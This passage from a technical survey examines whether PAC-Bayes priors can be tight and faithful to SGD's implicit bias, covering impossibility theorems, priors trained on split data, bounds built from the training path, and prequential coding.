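The third example causes the difference. Early in training, the neuron's output on this example is positive but its label is 0, so the gradient pushes the third weight down. Once the output reaches zero, the example has no further effect and the third weight stops changing. γ determines how far the weight has moved by then.

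On some data that the weight vectors (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.04) both fit, training picks the first, and on other data that both fit, it picks the second. An implicit regularizer would therefore have to penalize them equally. Rotating the inputs rotates the solution, and scaling the labels scales it, so there are equally penalized pairs throughout weight space. Vardi and Shamir prove that chains of these pairs connect all nonzero weights, so the penalty must be constant away from zero. A prior that is flat in this way would not describe training, because it would spread its probability along the whole line of solutions, whereas training picks one point on it.

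Placing the prior on functions instead of weights doesn't help either, because different nonzero weights always make this neuron compute different functions. For the input (0, 0, −10), the solution with s = 0 outputs 0 and the one with s = −0.21 outputs 2.1.

The theorem rules out a prior that is exactly faithful on all data, but it leaves room for one that is roughly faithful, because a fixed penalty can still be approximately right. If an activation function never decreases, gradient flow never moves the weights further from any zero-loss solution, so training ends at most twice as far from the starting point as the nearest solution is. In the example with γ = 5, the trained weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution. If the activation function is strictly increasing, which ReLU is not, the distance from the starting weights is an exact implicit regularizer.

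Vardi and Shamir found a similar result for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trainable output weight. Training starting with weights near zero keeps the two layers equal in size, and a penalty can express only this preference. The proof assumes a property of gradient flow that they checked only numerically.

### Allowing the prior to depend on the source

A PAC-Bayes prior may depend on the data source, as the ideal prior does, so using a separate prior for each source is also allowed. Dauber and colleagues' second group of results covers this case for regularizers chosen with full knowledge of the source.

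The weights now come in many separate pairs. Each example affects one random pair, and a coin flip decides which of two losses it applies. The two losses push the pair in different directions, but after a single step both possible positions are equally good under either loss. SGD's final weights therefore record the coin flips, which have no effect on performance. Two training sets from the same source produce weights that are far apart, though each result fits the other training set just as well.

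A strongly convex penalty again has a single lowest point, so it can't account for both results. Dauber and colleagues prove that for every such penalty, with probability at least 1/10, some other weights fit the training set at least as well as SGD's and have a clearly lower penalty.

The consequences for a prior are worse than in the two-weight example. If there are many more pairs than examples, nearly all the 10,000 examples in a training set affect a pair that no other example affects. Nearly 10,000 coin flips can then be recovered from the final weights. Each flip adds at least 0.69 nats to the expected KL, even under the ideal prior, for a total of about 6,900 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the square-root bound then has a margin of 0.59, although SGD comes within 0.01 of the best possible loss. The ideal prior also isn't faithful, because it spreads its probability over all the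 patterns of coin flips, while SGD returns only the pattern in its training set. Even a prior chosen for this source alone therefore gives neither a tight bound nor a faithful description of SGD.

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) constructs convex problems on which PAC-Bayes bounds don't explain why gradient descent generalizes, even with the ideal prior and Gaussian noise added to the final weights. Adding noise is the usual remedy for weights that record too much detail.

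Dauber and colleagues also study arbitrary regularizers. They accept that almost any algorithm has some bias on a given source, and ask whether that bias is enough to explain generalization. For any regularizer, they consider the set of all weights that do at least as well as SGD's on both training loss and penalty. If the regularizer explained SGD's success, any weights in this set should generalize well. They show that, with probability at least 1/10, the set is so rich that on some convex problem a learner choosing freely from it could fit 2T examples perfectly and still have a higher expected loss.

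This is a demanding test, because the learner can overfit on a different problem from the one SGD was solving. The guaranteed excess loss is also tiny, about 0.00003 for a step size of 3/√T, although it doesn't shrink as T grows. The result also requires the number of weights to be at least roughly proportional to the number of examples, because with far more examples than weights, keeping the weights within a ball is enough to guarantee generalization.

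### Learning where a threshold lies

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that PAC-Bayes can fail on a very easy problem. The inputs are whole numbers, and the label is −1 up to an unknown threshold and +1 above it. A learner can choose any threshold that fits the data. It will then make mistakes only between the largest training input labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1, and few new inputs are likely to fall in that gap. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

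Livni and Moran show that no PAC-Bayes bound can establish this for all data sources. For any learner, any number of examples and any number N, however large, there is a hard source whose labels some threshold fits perfectly. On that source, for every prior, even one that depends on the source, the probability is at least 1/16 that either the KL exceeds N or the true error exceeds 1/4.

The proof uses Ramsey theory, which studies the orderly patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure. For any learner, there is a large set of numbers on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the inputs rather than their values. Livni and Moran draw the inputs uniformly from this set and put the true threshold in the middle. An accurate learner must switch from −1 to +1 near the threshold. Since its predictions depend almost entirely on order, its probability of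 predicting +1 has to jump at one of the training examples, and if that example moves, the jump moves with it. The posterior therefore reveals the example's position among a huge number of possible positions, and a prior can't assign a high probability to all of them.

They conclude that an algorithm able to learn thresholds is not biased "in the PAC-Bayes sense" towards any prior. This means that its KL from any given prior is not always small, so no prior is always tight. A prior can still be perfectly faithful. Suppose a learner draws uniformly from all the thresholds between 1 and 10^1000 that fit its data. Restricting the uniform prior to those thresholds gives exactly the learner's output distribution on every training set, so the prior is both faithful and general.

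Now suppose the inputs are powers of ten up to 10^1000, and the true threshold is 10^500. With 100 examples, the smallest input labelled +1 is typically around 10^510, and the learner's error is about 1%. But only one threshold in 10^490 fits the data, so the KL is about 1,130 nats and the bound is vacuous. A prior designed for powers of ten would do much better on this source. Livni and Moran's theorem shows that on a large enough range of numbers, for every learner there is some source where redesigning the prior doesn't help.

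The range must be very large for the theorem to matter, because the number of examples it requires grows only as fast as log*(n), where n is the size of the range and log* counts how many times we must take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. For 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, log* is 5 in base 2. If thresholds are stored in 32 bits, a uniform prior gives a KL of 22 nats and, with 50,000 examples, a margin of 0.018. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on the size of the range perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

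They also point out that no single source is hard for every learner. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can pick a short list of thresholds such that one of them is always nearly right. With a uniform prior over a list of 200, the KL is at most 5.3 nats. But the learner has to use the list, so this changes the algorithm as well as the prior.

The obstacle for thresholds also applies to every other class of functions with infinite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that predicts labels one at a time. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses Livni and Moran's theorem to show that no learner for such a class can keep its KL under control on every source, even with priors that depend on the source.

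Alquier reports that *conditional* PAC-Bayes bounds later solved the threshold problem. In these bounds, the prior may depend on a pool of twice as many examples as the learner uses, but not on which half became the training set. But *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* proves that the conditional bound also fails for gradient descent on some convex problems.

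### When no measure can be tight

If PAC-Bayes bounds are loose, some other formula might do better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any formula can estimate the true error from the training set and the learned model alone. A *uniformly tight* formula would have to be accurate for every learning algorithm and every data source.

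Suppose the available models can label a set of inputs in every possible way, and the training set contains half of these inputs. A model that fits the training labels may also be correct on the other half, in which case its true error is zero. But if coin flips determine the other half's labels, the same model gets about half of them wrong, and its true error is about 25%. The formula uses the same training set and model in both cases, so it gives the same estimate, which must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

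Gastpar and colleagues prove that this failure is common and doesn't depend on one strange source. They consider two situations, one where the learner happens to favour the true function and one where the learner and labels are chosen at random. Any formula is off by about one eighth or more at least about half the time in one of the two. A valid upper bound has to allow for the random case, so it will be loose when the learner favours the true function. They argue that the theorem covers many published bounds, including PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness, but acknowledge that others disagree about which bounds it covers.

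In Gastpar and colleagues' next theorem, the formula can use a complete description of the learner, but this helps less than one might hope. Their example is *parity*, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has a true error of either 0 or 50%.

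With fewer examples than input bits, more than one parity function fits the training set. A learner that favours some of these functions does well when the true function is among them, but other parity functions could have produced the same data. For any learner with a suitably structured preference, every formula is off by at least 25 percentage points on some source with probability at least 14%. For deterministic learners with at least six examples, that minimum rises to 32%. In a version with 11 possible labels, the formula is off by about 45 points with probability above 40%. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip would be wrong half the time. Some networks can learn parities with SGD, so the result isn't limited to artificial learners.

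A complete description of SGD would include its bias, so even a perfectly faithful prior couldn't give a tight bound on every source. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prior, or tight bounds for a particular combination of algorithm and data source. Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on bounds of this second kind.

### Do real problems behave like this?

In all these theorems, the difficult problem is chosen after the penalty, the learner or the formula is fixed. Someone who wants a prior for photographs labelled by people can reasonably object that she will never meet inputs spaced like powers of ten, or losses that store coin flips in the weights. Real networks often have more weights than examples, as Dauber and colleagues' results require, but their losses are not convex, so the theorems don't apply to them directly.

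Gastpar and colleagues largely accept this reply. They suggest that anyone who proposes a bound should either state the "natural" data sources for which it is meant to be tight or make an explicit assumption about the algorithm that rules out the kind of learning in their theorem. They add that natural inputs are not enough, because their first theorem still applies to a standard set of images if we assume nothing about how the labels relate to them. The assumption has to cover the labels, and past success alone can't establish it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves that however many labelling problems we have seen, every labelling of the next one remains logically possible.

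The experiments on random networks are consistent with this, since the function prior's match with SGD on digits failed when the labels were random. A prior could therefore still be approximately faithful on a stated family of natural problems, but experiments are needed to test whether a given prior is.

Vardi and Shamir's result is harder to dismiss as a worst case, because its neuron, loss and three training examples are all ordinary. Many ReLU networks probably contain neurons whose weights a training example changes for a while and then stops changing. The resulting shifts in the weights may be small, as they were in Vardi and Shamir's construction, but they can change the output on inputs unlike any in the training set.

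Vardi and Shamir suggest either accepting an approximate penalty or letting the penalty depend on the data in some simple way. The dependence must be simple because otherwise one could assign a penalty of 0 to whatever weights training returns and 1 to all others, which would match the algorithm on every dataset without explaining anything.

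## Does a prior that has seen some of the data encode the bias or the answer?

Vardi and Shamir's second suggestion, a penalty that depends on the data in some simple way, has a counterpart for priors. We can train the prior on part of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest. This gives far tighter bounds than any of the data-free priors so far. But such a prior may already contain most of what SGD learned, in which case it can't explain why SGD learned that rather than something else.

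### Why splitting the data is valid

Divide the training set into two parts, S₁ and S₂, and use only S₁ to choose a prior P₁. The examples are independent, so S₁ carries no information about which examples ended up in S₂. As far as S₂ is concerned, P₁ might as well have been chosen years earlier. The usual bound therefore holds with S₂ as its training set:

true error of Q ≤ error of Q on S₂ + √[ (KL(Q||P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ)) / 2n₂ ],

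where n₂ is the number of examples in S₂. The posterior Q may still depend on all the data, because the bound holds for every Q at once.

For the same KL, splitting the data loosens the bound because n₂ is smaller than n. In the earlier example, a KL of 5,000 nats with 50,000 examples gave a margin of 0.224. If the prior uses half of the examples, the margin improves only if the KL falls below about 2,500 nats. At 500 nats, the margin would be 0.10.

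### Training a prior with SGD

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a procedure for networks trained with SGD:

1. Fix the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Let S₁ be the first part of the data in that order, say the first 20%.
2. Run SGD once through S₁, then make two copies of the network.
3. Train the first copy further on S₁ alone, and centre the prior on its weights. The prior is a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Train the second copy on all the data until its training error falls to a chosen level, and centre the posterior on its weights, with the same variance as the prior.
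4. Measure the posterior's error on S₂, compute the KL, and put both into the bound.

With equal variances σ², the KL is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.01 and the centres are 0.3 apart, the KL is 0.09/0.0002 = 450 nats. Doubling σ would cut it to about 112 nats, but the extra noise in the weights would usually raise the error. The researcher may try several variances and several stopping points for the first copy and keep the best, provided she adds a small term to the bound to account for the choice.

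### The ideal prior once part of the data is known

The ideal prior averages SGD's output over all possible training sets. When the prior can depend on S₁, its counterpart holds S₁ fixed and averages only over possible draws of the rest of the training set. This prior has the lowest expected KL among those that use only S₁ from the sample.

This prior can give a tighter bound than the ordinary ideal prior, which surprised people who saw data-dependent priors as rough estimates of the ideal one. For bounds that simply add the KL, the paper shows that using S₁ tightens the bound exactly when it lowers the KL *per evaluated example* by more than two effects combined. The network may make more errors on S₂ than on the whole training set, and a smaller sample leaves more uncertainty. The first effect is zero on average if S₁ is a random part of the data, and the second is usually tiny.

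The gain can be large, as it is for the linear classifier with 100 training examples, where even the ideal prior gives a vacuous bound. The learner adds the t-th example to its weights with a step of size 1/t, so that example's share of the noise variance is proportional to 1/t². The first example contributes 61% of the variance, and the first 24 contribute 98%. Conditioning on those 24 examples leaves only 2% of the variance unpredictable, so the expected bound falls to about 0.15.

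The prior improves by encoding the particular noise in these 24 examples. Even someone who knew the data source perfectly and knew exactly how the learner works couldn't predict that noise. So the improvement comes from information about one sample and is not new evidence about the learner's inductive bias.

### What happened with real networks

Nobody can compute the ideal prior for a neural network, with or without S₁. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* approximates its centre by running SGD with the same seed on S₁ plus fresh images in place of S₂. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the fresh images brought the result closer to SGD's final weights when S₁ was small, but once S₁ held 40% of the data, training on S₁ alone came just as close.

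The best bound for an SGD-trained network on MNIST was about 11%, with a prior trained without fresh images. Lotfi and colleagues later came close to this bound without using any data for the prior. For all three combinations of network and dataset, using some data for the prior gave a better bound than using none.

The bound got looser as SGD trained longer and reached a lower training error. The paper suggests that late training moves the weights in ways the prior can't predict well. This is a problem for anyone who wants a description of SGD's bias, because people usually train networks until they fit the data closely, and the prior is worst at predicting those networks.

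Replacing the final SGD run with a run that minimises the bound gave much tighter bounds. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a prior centred on the random starting weights gave a bound of 30.3%, and a prior trained on 70% of the data gave 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, the best bound was about 23%, for a noisy network with an error of about 20%. Ordinary SGD reached an error of 16% with the same architecture. The paper presents this method as a new learning algorithm, not as an account of SGD.

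### A prior that uses all the data, but only slightly

*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* lets the prior depend on the whole training set, rather than on one part of a split, as long as no single example has much influence on it. Such a prior is meant to reflect the data source more than the particular sample.

*Differential privacy* makes this precise. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that is a change of at most about 10.5%. If a procedure with this property chooses the prior, Maurer's bound still holds on all n examples once we replace ln(2√n/δ) with ln(4√n/δ) and add a penalty to its right-hand side:

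ε²/2 + ε·√( ln(4/δ) / 2n ).

For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.0057, equivalent to about 280 extra nats of KL. With ε = 1 the penalty is 0.507, or about 25,000 nats. The upper bound on the error would then be 40% even for a network with no training errors and a KL of zero. A smaller ε lowers the penalty but ties the prior less closely to the data, so the KL tends to rise.

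One private procedure draws weights from a Gibbs posterior and uses them as the centre of a Gaussian prior. For a loss between 0 and 1, a single draw has ε = 2λ/n, where λ multiplies the training loss in the exponent. With n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 therefore allows a λ of 2,500. Exact sampling is intractable for a network, but the paper proves that an approximate sample is good enough if it is close to a private one. Under suitable conditions, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to SGD's updates, can provide such a sample.

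The resulting prior depends on the data in a simpler and more controlled way than a prior trained on half the data. It is the wrong prior for studying SGD's bias, though, because a Gibbs posterior weights models with the same training loss according to the flat prior it was built on, not according to how likely SGD is to find them.

### The tightest bounds for image classifiers

The tightest results reported in 2022 used split data. In *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022) trained noisy networks to minimise a bound on the classification error directly. Most earlier methods minimised a smoother substitute for the error, because counting mistakes gives no useful gradient. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on the first part of the data, then used their subspace compression to describe only the later changes to its weights.

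| Data | Lotfi and colleagues, no data in the prior | Lotfi and colleagues, data in the prior | Clerico and colleagues (share of data used for the prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 1.44% (50%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 18.55% (50%), 15.95% (70%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 44.4% | |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | |

On every dataset, using data for the prior turned a weak guarantee into a fairly strong one. The compression method was the same in the first two columns, so the improvement comes from the training that produced the prior, which is not counted in the bound.

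### How much learning is left for the posterior?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that their own best bounds don't explain generalization. A bound of this kind penalizes only the change from the prior to the posterior, not any learning that went into the prior. When their method set the amount of adaptation itself, it adapted very little, and the KL divergence was at or near zero. The bound then reduces to the simple bound for a single fixed model, applied to the prior on data it wasn't trained on. They computed that simple bound for a prior trained on only a small fraction of the data, and it matched or beat earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds.

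They also note that, with a data-free prior, a short description of the network can be part of a message from which a receiver reconstructs all the training labels. With a prior trained on S₁, the receiver must already have weights that depend on the labels in S₁, so the message no longer accounts for the whole training set.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing fourteen bounds published by Pérez-Ortiz and others. They compared each bound with the guarantee from training only on S₁ and using S₂ as an ordinary test set. The test-set guarantee was better in thirteen cases. They also point out that a tight bound of this kind usually needs a prior with a small variance, which keeps the posterior very close to the prior. This fits their theorem that a strong guarantee requires a prior with enough probability on accurate models, which the prior gets from training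 on S₁.

Their analysis also offers an explanation for a finding that puzzled Pérez-Ortiz and others, who saw the KL fall as their networks grew. Larger networks learned more accurate priors from S₁, so the posterior had less to improve. The bound does not explain why larger networks learn better from S₁.

### One network, two bounds

Clerico and colleagues trained a nine-layer noisy network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images to get a prior, which misclassified 19.30% of the other 25,000. Further training on those other images gave a posterior that misclassified 19.12% of them. The PAC-Bayes bound on the posterior's true error was 20.66%, with 96.5% confidence.

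The alternative is to skip the further training and treat the second half as a test set for the prior. Both networks are random, so both bounds must include an allowance for estimating an average error from a finite number of draws. This allowance is about 0.33 percentage points with the 150,000 draws that Clerico and colleagues used.

| | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|
| Network it applies to | posterior, trained on both halves | prior, trained on the first half |
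| Error on the second half | 19.12% | 19.30% |
| Allowance for random draws | 0.33 points | 0.33 points |
| KL and confidence terms | 11.2 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Resulting margin | 1.21 points | 0.86 points |
| Upper bound on the true error | 20.66% | 20.49% |

The test-set column uses the square-root formula for a single fixed model. With the sharper form that the PAC-Bayes column uses, the test-set bound would be about 20.3%.

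Of the 11.2 nats in the PAC-Bayes bound, 1.8 are KL. The other 9.4 are the confidence term, which is larger than in the test-set bound because the PAC-Bayes bound has to hold for every posterior at once. Training on 25,000 more images thus moved the distribution over networks by 1.8 nats and lowered the error on those images by 0.18 points, which wasn't enough to offset the PAC-Bayes bound's extra 7.5 nats. On MNIST, the corresponding error fell from 1.08% to 1.04%.

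### Can the position of the prior tell us about SGD?

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* argues that the test-set bound and the PAC-Bayes bound serve different purposes. A test set can certify only a network that was not trained on it, and it shows that the network generalises but not why. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network trained on all the data, and it is tight only if the network's weights end up close to what we could predict from S₁.

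Two independent SGD runs can finish at very different weights, even on the same data. In the paper's experiments, when a run on S₁ alone and a run on all the data shared a seed and the first part of the first pass, their final weights were often strongly correlated, and more so the larger S₁ was. The paper concludes that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training. After the early steps, the remaining examples don't change the final weights much.

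This stability is a real property of SGD that no test-set bound reveals, and it isn't automatic. Suppose we gave the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in S₂ random labels and trained the network until it fitted them all. Its true error would be 90%, so for Maurer's bound to hold, the KL from any prior trained on S₁ would have to be more than 57,000 nats. On real labels, a small KL shows that S₁ already contained most of what SGD would learn from S₂. (The 1.8 nats of Clerico and colleagues overstate this, because they trained the posterior to keep its KL small. The experiments with ordinary SGD are better evidence.)

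But SGD's stability after the early steps is different from its initial bias toward some networks over others. In the earlier example, networks A and B both fit the data, and SGD reaches A for 90% of seeds and B for 10%. The run on S₁ will probably already be heading for whichever network the seed leads to, so the prior will sit near that network. The KL is small in either case, but neither prior encodes the 90–10 split.

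A small KL implies faithfulness in one narrow sense. One term of the total KL measures how far the prior, restricted to well-fitting models, is from the posterior, so when the total is 1.8 nats, that term is at most 1.8 nats. With a data-free prior and a KL of thousands of nats, that term could be large. However, the posterior here is a distribution around the result of one run, and the prior is close to it because it started from the same seed and was trained on half of the same data, which together determine most of that result.

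We could recover the split by training priors on S₁ with many seeds and mixing them. An equal mixture of 1,000 such priors raises the KL by at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats over using any one of them alone, which would hardly change the bound. About 900 of the 1,000 would be near A, so the frequencies would describe SGD's bias quite well, at least on this data source. But we would have estimated those frequencies by running SGD 1,000 times and counting, much as Mingard and colleagues did, and the PAC-Bayes bound would not have contributed to the estimate.

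The mixture also lacks the simple dependence on data that Vardi and Shamir asked for. Only the recipe "run SGD on part of the data" carries over from one problem to the next. That recipe is general and may be accurate, but it relies on SGD itself to describe SGD's bias.

### A pretrained model as the prior

Fine-tuning, or training an existing network further on a new task, raises the same issue on a larger scale. The pretrained weights can serve as the centre of the prior, or as the reference point for a description-length prior, as long as the fine-tuning examples are independent of the pretraining data. If the pretraining data included some of the fine-tuning examples, the prior has been fitted to data used to evaluate the bound, and the guarantee no longer holds.

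Lotfi and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet lowered their CIFAR-100 bound from 94.6% to 81.3%, and that pretraining on photographs of house numbers lowered their MNIST bound from 11.6% to 9.0%. Pretraining can also raise the bound. If the new task is very different from the pretraining task, a good solution may take more bits to describe relative to the pretrained weights than relative to random ones.

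These bounds are more informative than those from a split dataset in that they cover more of the learning. Pretraining on ImageNet doesn't teach a network the CIFAR-100 labels, so the network still has to learn them after the prior is fixed, and the bound covers that learning. However, the CIFAR-100 bound of 81.3% is much weaker than the 44.4% from a prior trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

A bound for fine-tuning doesn't constrain what happened during pretraining. A fine-tuned model could have a KL of a few nats and a very good guarantee on the fine-tuning task, even if everything that distinguishes it from other models with the same performance came from pretraining. To explain why pretraining produced those weights rather than others that fit its data equally well, we would need a prior for pretraining that starts from random weights and accounts for what the network learns at every step.

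## Can the prior be built from the training run itself?

A training run is a path through weight space, from the random starting weights to the final ones. A prior can assign a probability to each path instead of only to the final weights. Such a prior predicts each step from the weights reached so far, and the KL is the total error of these predictions.

### Noisy gradient descent

Let Q be the distribution of the paths that training takes, and P the prior's distribution over paths. If both begin at the same starting weights, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

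KL(Q||P) = sum over steps of the average KL between Q's and P's distributions for the next weights.

The KL of the final weights can't be larger than this sum, because the final weights are only one part of the path. An upper limit on the sum can therefore replace the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound on the final network.

Luo, Bei and Li (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior*, apply this to gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every step of gradient descent. Their prior follows the same procedure but uses only J, a random subset of the training set chosen before training. Starting from the same weights, Q and P both predict a Gaussian of the same width for the next step, but with different centres. Let γ be the learning rate, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, and g the average gradient on all the data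 minus the average gradient on J. The step then adds

γ² ‖g‖² / 2σ²

to the KL. If γ and σ are both 0.01 and g has length 0.5, that is 0.125 nats per step, or 125 nats over 1,000 steps. Halving the noise raises the total to 500 nats.

Because J is random, its average gradient is usually close to the average on all the data, and Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. Suppose J holds 25,000 of 50,000 examples, no example has a gradient longer than 10, and σ equals γ. With 95% confidence, 1,000 steps add at most about 40 nats. If each step uses a random batch of 100 examples, this limit rises to about 4,000 nats, because the gradient of a small batch differs much more from the average on J.

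These totals are small because the noise is large. In a network with a million weights, noise of size σ in each weight has a total length of about 1,000σ, a hundred times the longest gradient step in this example. Luo and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others showing that Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction approximates SGD's noise poorly. A prior can therefore predict noisy descent well without describing SGD's bias.

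### Rounding the steps instead

Without added noise, and with the seed fixed, the next weights are a single point, and a smooth prior gives an infinite KL. Luo and colleagues avoid this by rounding part of each step. Their *floored* gradient descent works as follows:

1. Compute the average gradient on J and the step it would produce.
2. Compute the correction that would turn this into an ordinary step on all the data.
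3. For each weight, round the correction toward zero to a whole multiple of a fixed precision ε.
4. Apply the step from J together with the rounded corrections.

With ε = 0.005, for example, corrections of 0.004, −0.003, 0.006 and 0.013 become 0, 0, 0.005 and 0.010, or 0, 0, 1 and 2 units of ε. Because the corrections are whole numbers of units, a prior can give each one a positive probability. The prior takes the same step on J but draws its corrections at random. A correction of a units has probability proportional to p^(a²), where p is tiny, so zero is by far the most likely correction.

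For a network with *d* weights and *T* steps, Luo and colleagues set *p* to 1/(*dT*). The bets on zero then add at most 3 nats over the whole run, and a correction of *a* units adds *a*² × ln(*dT*). Their MNIST network has 1.4 million weights and trained for 990 steps, so ln(*dT*) is about 21. The four corrections above would add about 5 × 21 = 105 nats.

The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the choice of J:

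true error ≤ ηC × (error outside J) + C × [ ln(dT) × Σ (γₜ/ε)² ‖gₜ‖² + ln(1/δ) + 3 ] / (n − m).

Here m is the number of examples in J, η is a positive number fixed in advance, and C = 1/(1 − e^−η). The sum uses the unrounded corrections, which are never smaller than the rounded ones. The theorem requires independent examples and a random J. The version for SGD also requires batches drawn at random, independently of the data. The loss doesn't have to be convex or smooth, and the learning rate is unrestricted.

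In the experiments, the floored methods had nearly the same training and test curves as ordinary gradient descent and SGD. The bound was 2.6% on MNIST, where the test error was 1.1%, and 19.8% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 18%.

The MNIST bound of 2.6% leaves room for very few corrections. With η = 1.5 and 30,000 images outside J, the numerator can be at most about 606 nats, even if the network makes no errors on those images. At 21 nats per unit, the whole run can include at most 28 one-unit corrections, out of nearly 1.4 billion chances to make one. Almost all the movement of the weights therefore came from the gradients on J. What the network learned from J is part of the prior, as in other bounds with split data.

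Luo and colleagues recognise that the images outside J might serve only as a test set. They respond that the error on these images was close to the error on the whole training set, and that both were well below the test error. But unlike ordinary SGD, the algorithm still depends on J, and they leave a similar bound for ordinary gradient descent and SGD as an open problem.

### Deterministic descent from a random start

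Gradient descent on the full training set has no random batches, but it still starts from random weights. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) uses only this randomness. Its prior is the distribution of the starting weights, and its posterior is the distribution of the weights after training. This posterior is the algorithm's actual output distribution on that training set, rather than a distribution made by adding noise to the weights from one run.

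One run gives only one draw from that distribution, but the bound needs only the probability density at that draw. Imagine a crowd of runs from slightly different starting weights. Where the training loss curves upward, neighbouring runs move closer together and the density rises. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

ln(density at the end) − ln(density at the start) = ∫ (sum of the curvatures in all directions) dt,

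where t is training time and the integral follows the run's own path. If a single weight has a curvature of 1, the runs are about 20 times closer together after three units of time, which adds ln 20, or 3 nats. With 471,000 weights and an average curvature of 0.01, the same three units would add about 14,000 nats.

The bound compares this final density with the prior's density at the same weights, and it applies to the single network that the run produced. Flat paths give lower bounds than sharply curved ones. As training continues, the runs concentrate at the minima, so the bound eventually becomes infinite. The researcher must also either choose the training time in advance or choose from a list of K times and add ln K to the complexity term.

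Clerico and colleagues extend the method to finite steps, provided the steps are small enough that different weight vectors never land on the same point. Each step adds ln(1/(1 − γλ)) for a direction with curvature λ. In the worst case, the total for one step is proportional to the number of weights, though Clerico and colleagues expect this to be too pessimistic in many cases. The framework also covers SGD and gradient descent with momentum.

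This prior is the function prior expressed in weights. The training path affects the bound only through the posterior. The bound can therefore reflect how strongly training concentrates the starting distribution, but the prior still doesn't change with the learning rate or batch size.

### A prior on the choice of examples

SGD also picks the training examples for each step at random. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, put the prior on these choices instead of on the weights, a construction they credit to London (2017). They study losses that compare two examples, as in learning to rank, so each step of SGD uses a random pair. The prior makes every pair equally likely, and the posterior is the distribution the algorithm samples pairs from, which may depend on the data.

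If the scheme draws uniformly from half of the pairs, each step adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL, and 10,000 steps add about 6,900 nats. In ordinary SGD, every pair is equally likely, so the prior and posterior are the same and the KL is zero. The guarantee then depends entirely on *stability*, a limit on how much the loss on any new pair can change when we replace one training example. Zhou and colleagues prove the required stability for convex losses, with suitable step sizes and numbers of steps.

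A uniform prior describes SGD's random choices perfectly but contains no information about which networks they produce. We would still have to run SGD to find out how often they produce network A instead of network B, and the KL is zero whatever the answer is.

### Prequential coding

A code can include the optimizer itself. In a *prequential code*, a sender and a receiver agree on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and the random seed. For image classification, both already have the images, and the sender transmits the labels in batches:

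1. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the predictions of the untrained network.
2. Both sides train identical copies of the network on that batch.
3. The sender encodes the next batch using the trained network's predictions, and both sides train again.

Sending a label takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gives it, so the total length is the sum of the losses on the batches, with the loss on each batch measured before the network trains on that batch. At the end, the receiver has the labels and can rebuild the trained network without being sent any weights.

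This code's prior is the distribution of networks that SGD produces when it trains on labels sampled from the network's own predictions. If random coin tosses replaced the sender's message, the receiver would decode labels drawn from those predictions, train on them, and then draw more labels from the updated network. Unlike the function prior or a code for finished weights, this prior depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

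The code is wasteful as a description of the network, because it must reproduce the exact training data. For a language model, each piece of text is both input and label, so if a document contains ten random digits, the code needs 33 bits for them, even if no model could learn anything from them except that they are random. The code therefore keeps growing with the dataset, even after the model has stopped improving.

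A common estimate of the information in the network alone subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network. This difference isn't the length of any code from which someone could rebuild the network.

### What the prequential regret measures

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define this difference more precisely in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* and call it the *prequential regret*. If the prequential code takes 60,000 bits and the final network could encode the same labels in 2,000, the regret is 58,000 bits.

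Write Y for the training labels and θ for the final weights. Hold the images fixed and let the labels and the random seed vary as they would under the data source. The *algorithm-induced distribution* T(θ) is the resulting distribution of final weights. It is the ideal prior with the images held fixed. The proof requires one condition:

probability of Y under the final network ≥ T(Y | θ),

where T(Y | θ) is the probability that Y were the training labels, given that training ended at θ. Applying Bayes' rule to T then gives

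regret ≥ ln( T(θ | Y) / T(θ) ) + ln( P(Y) / Q(Y) ),

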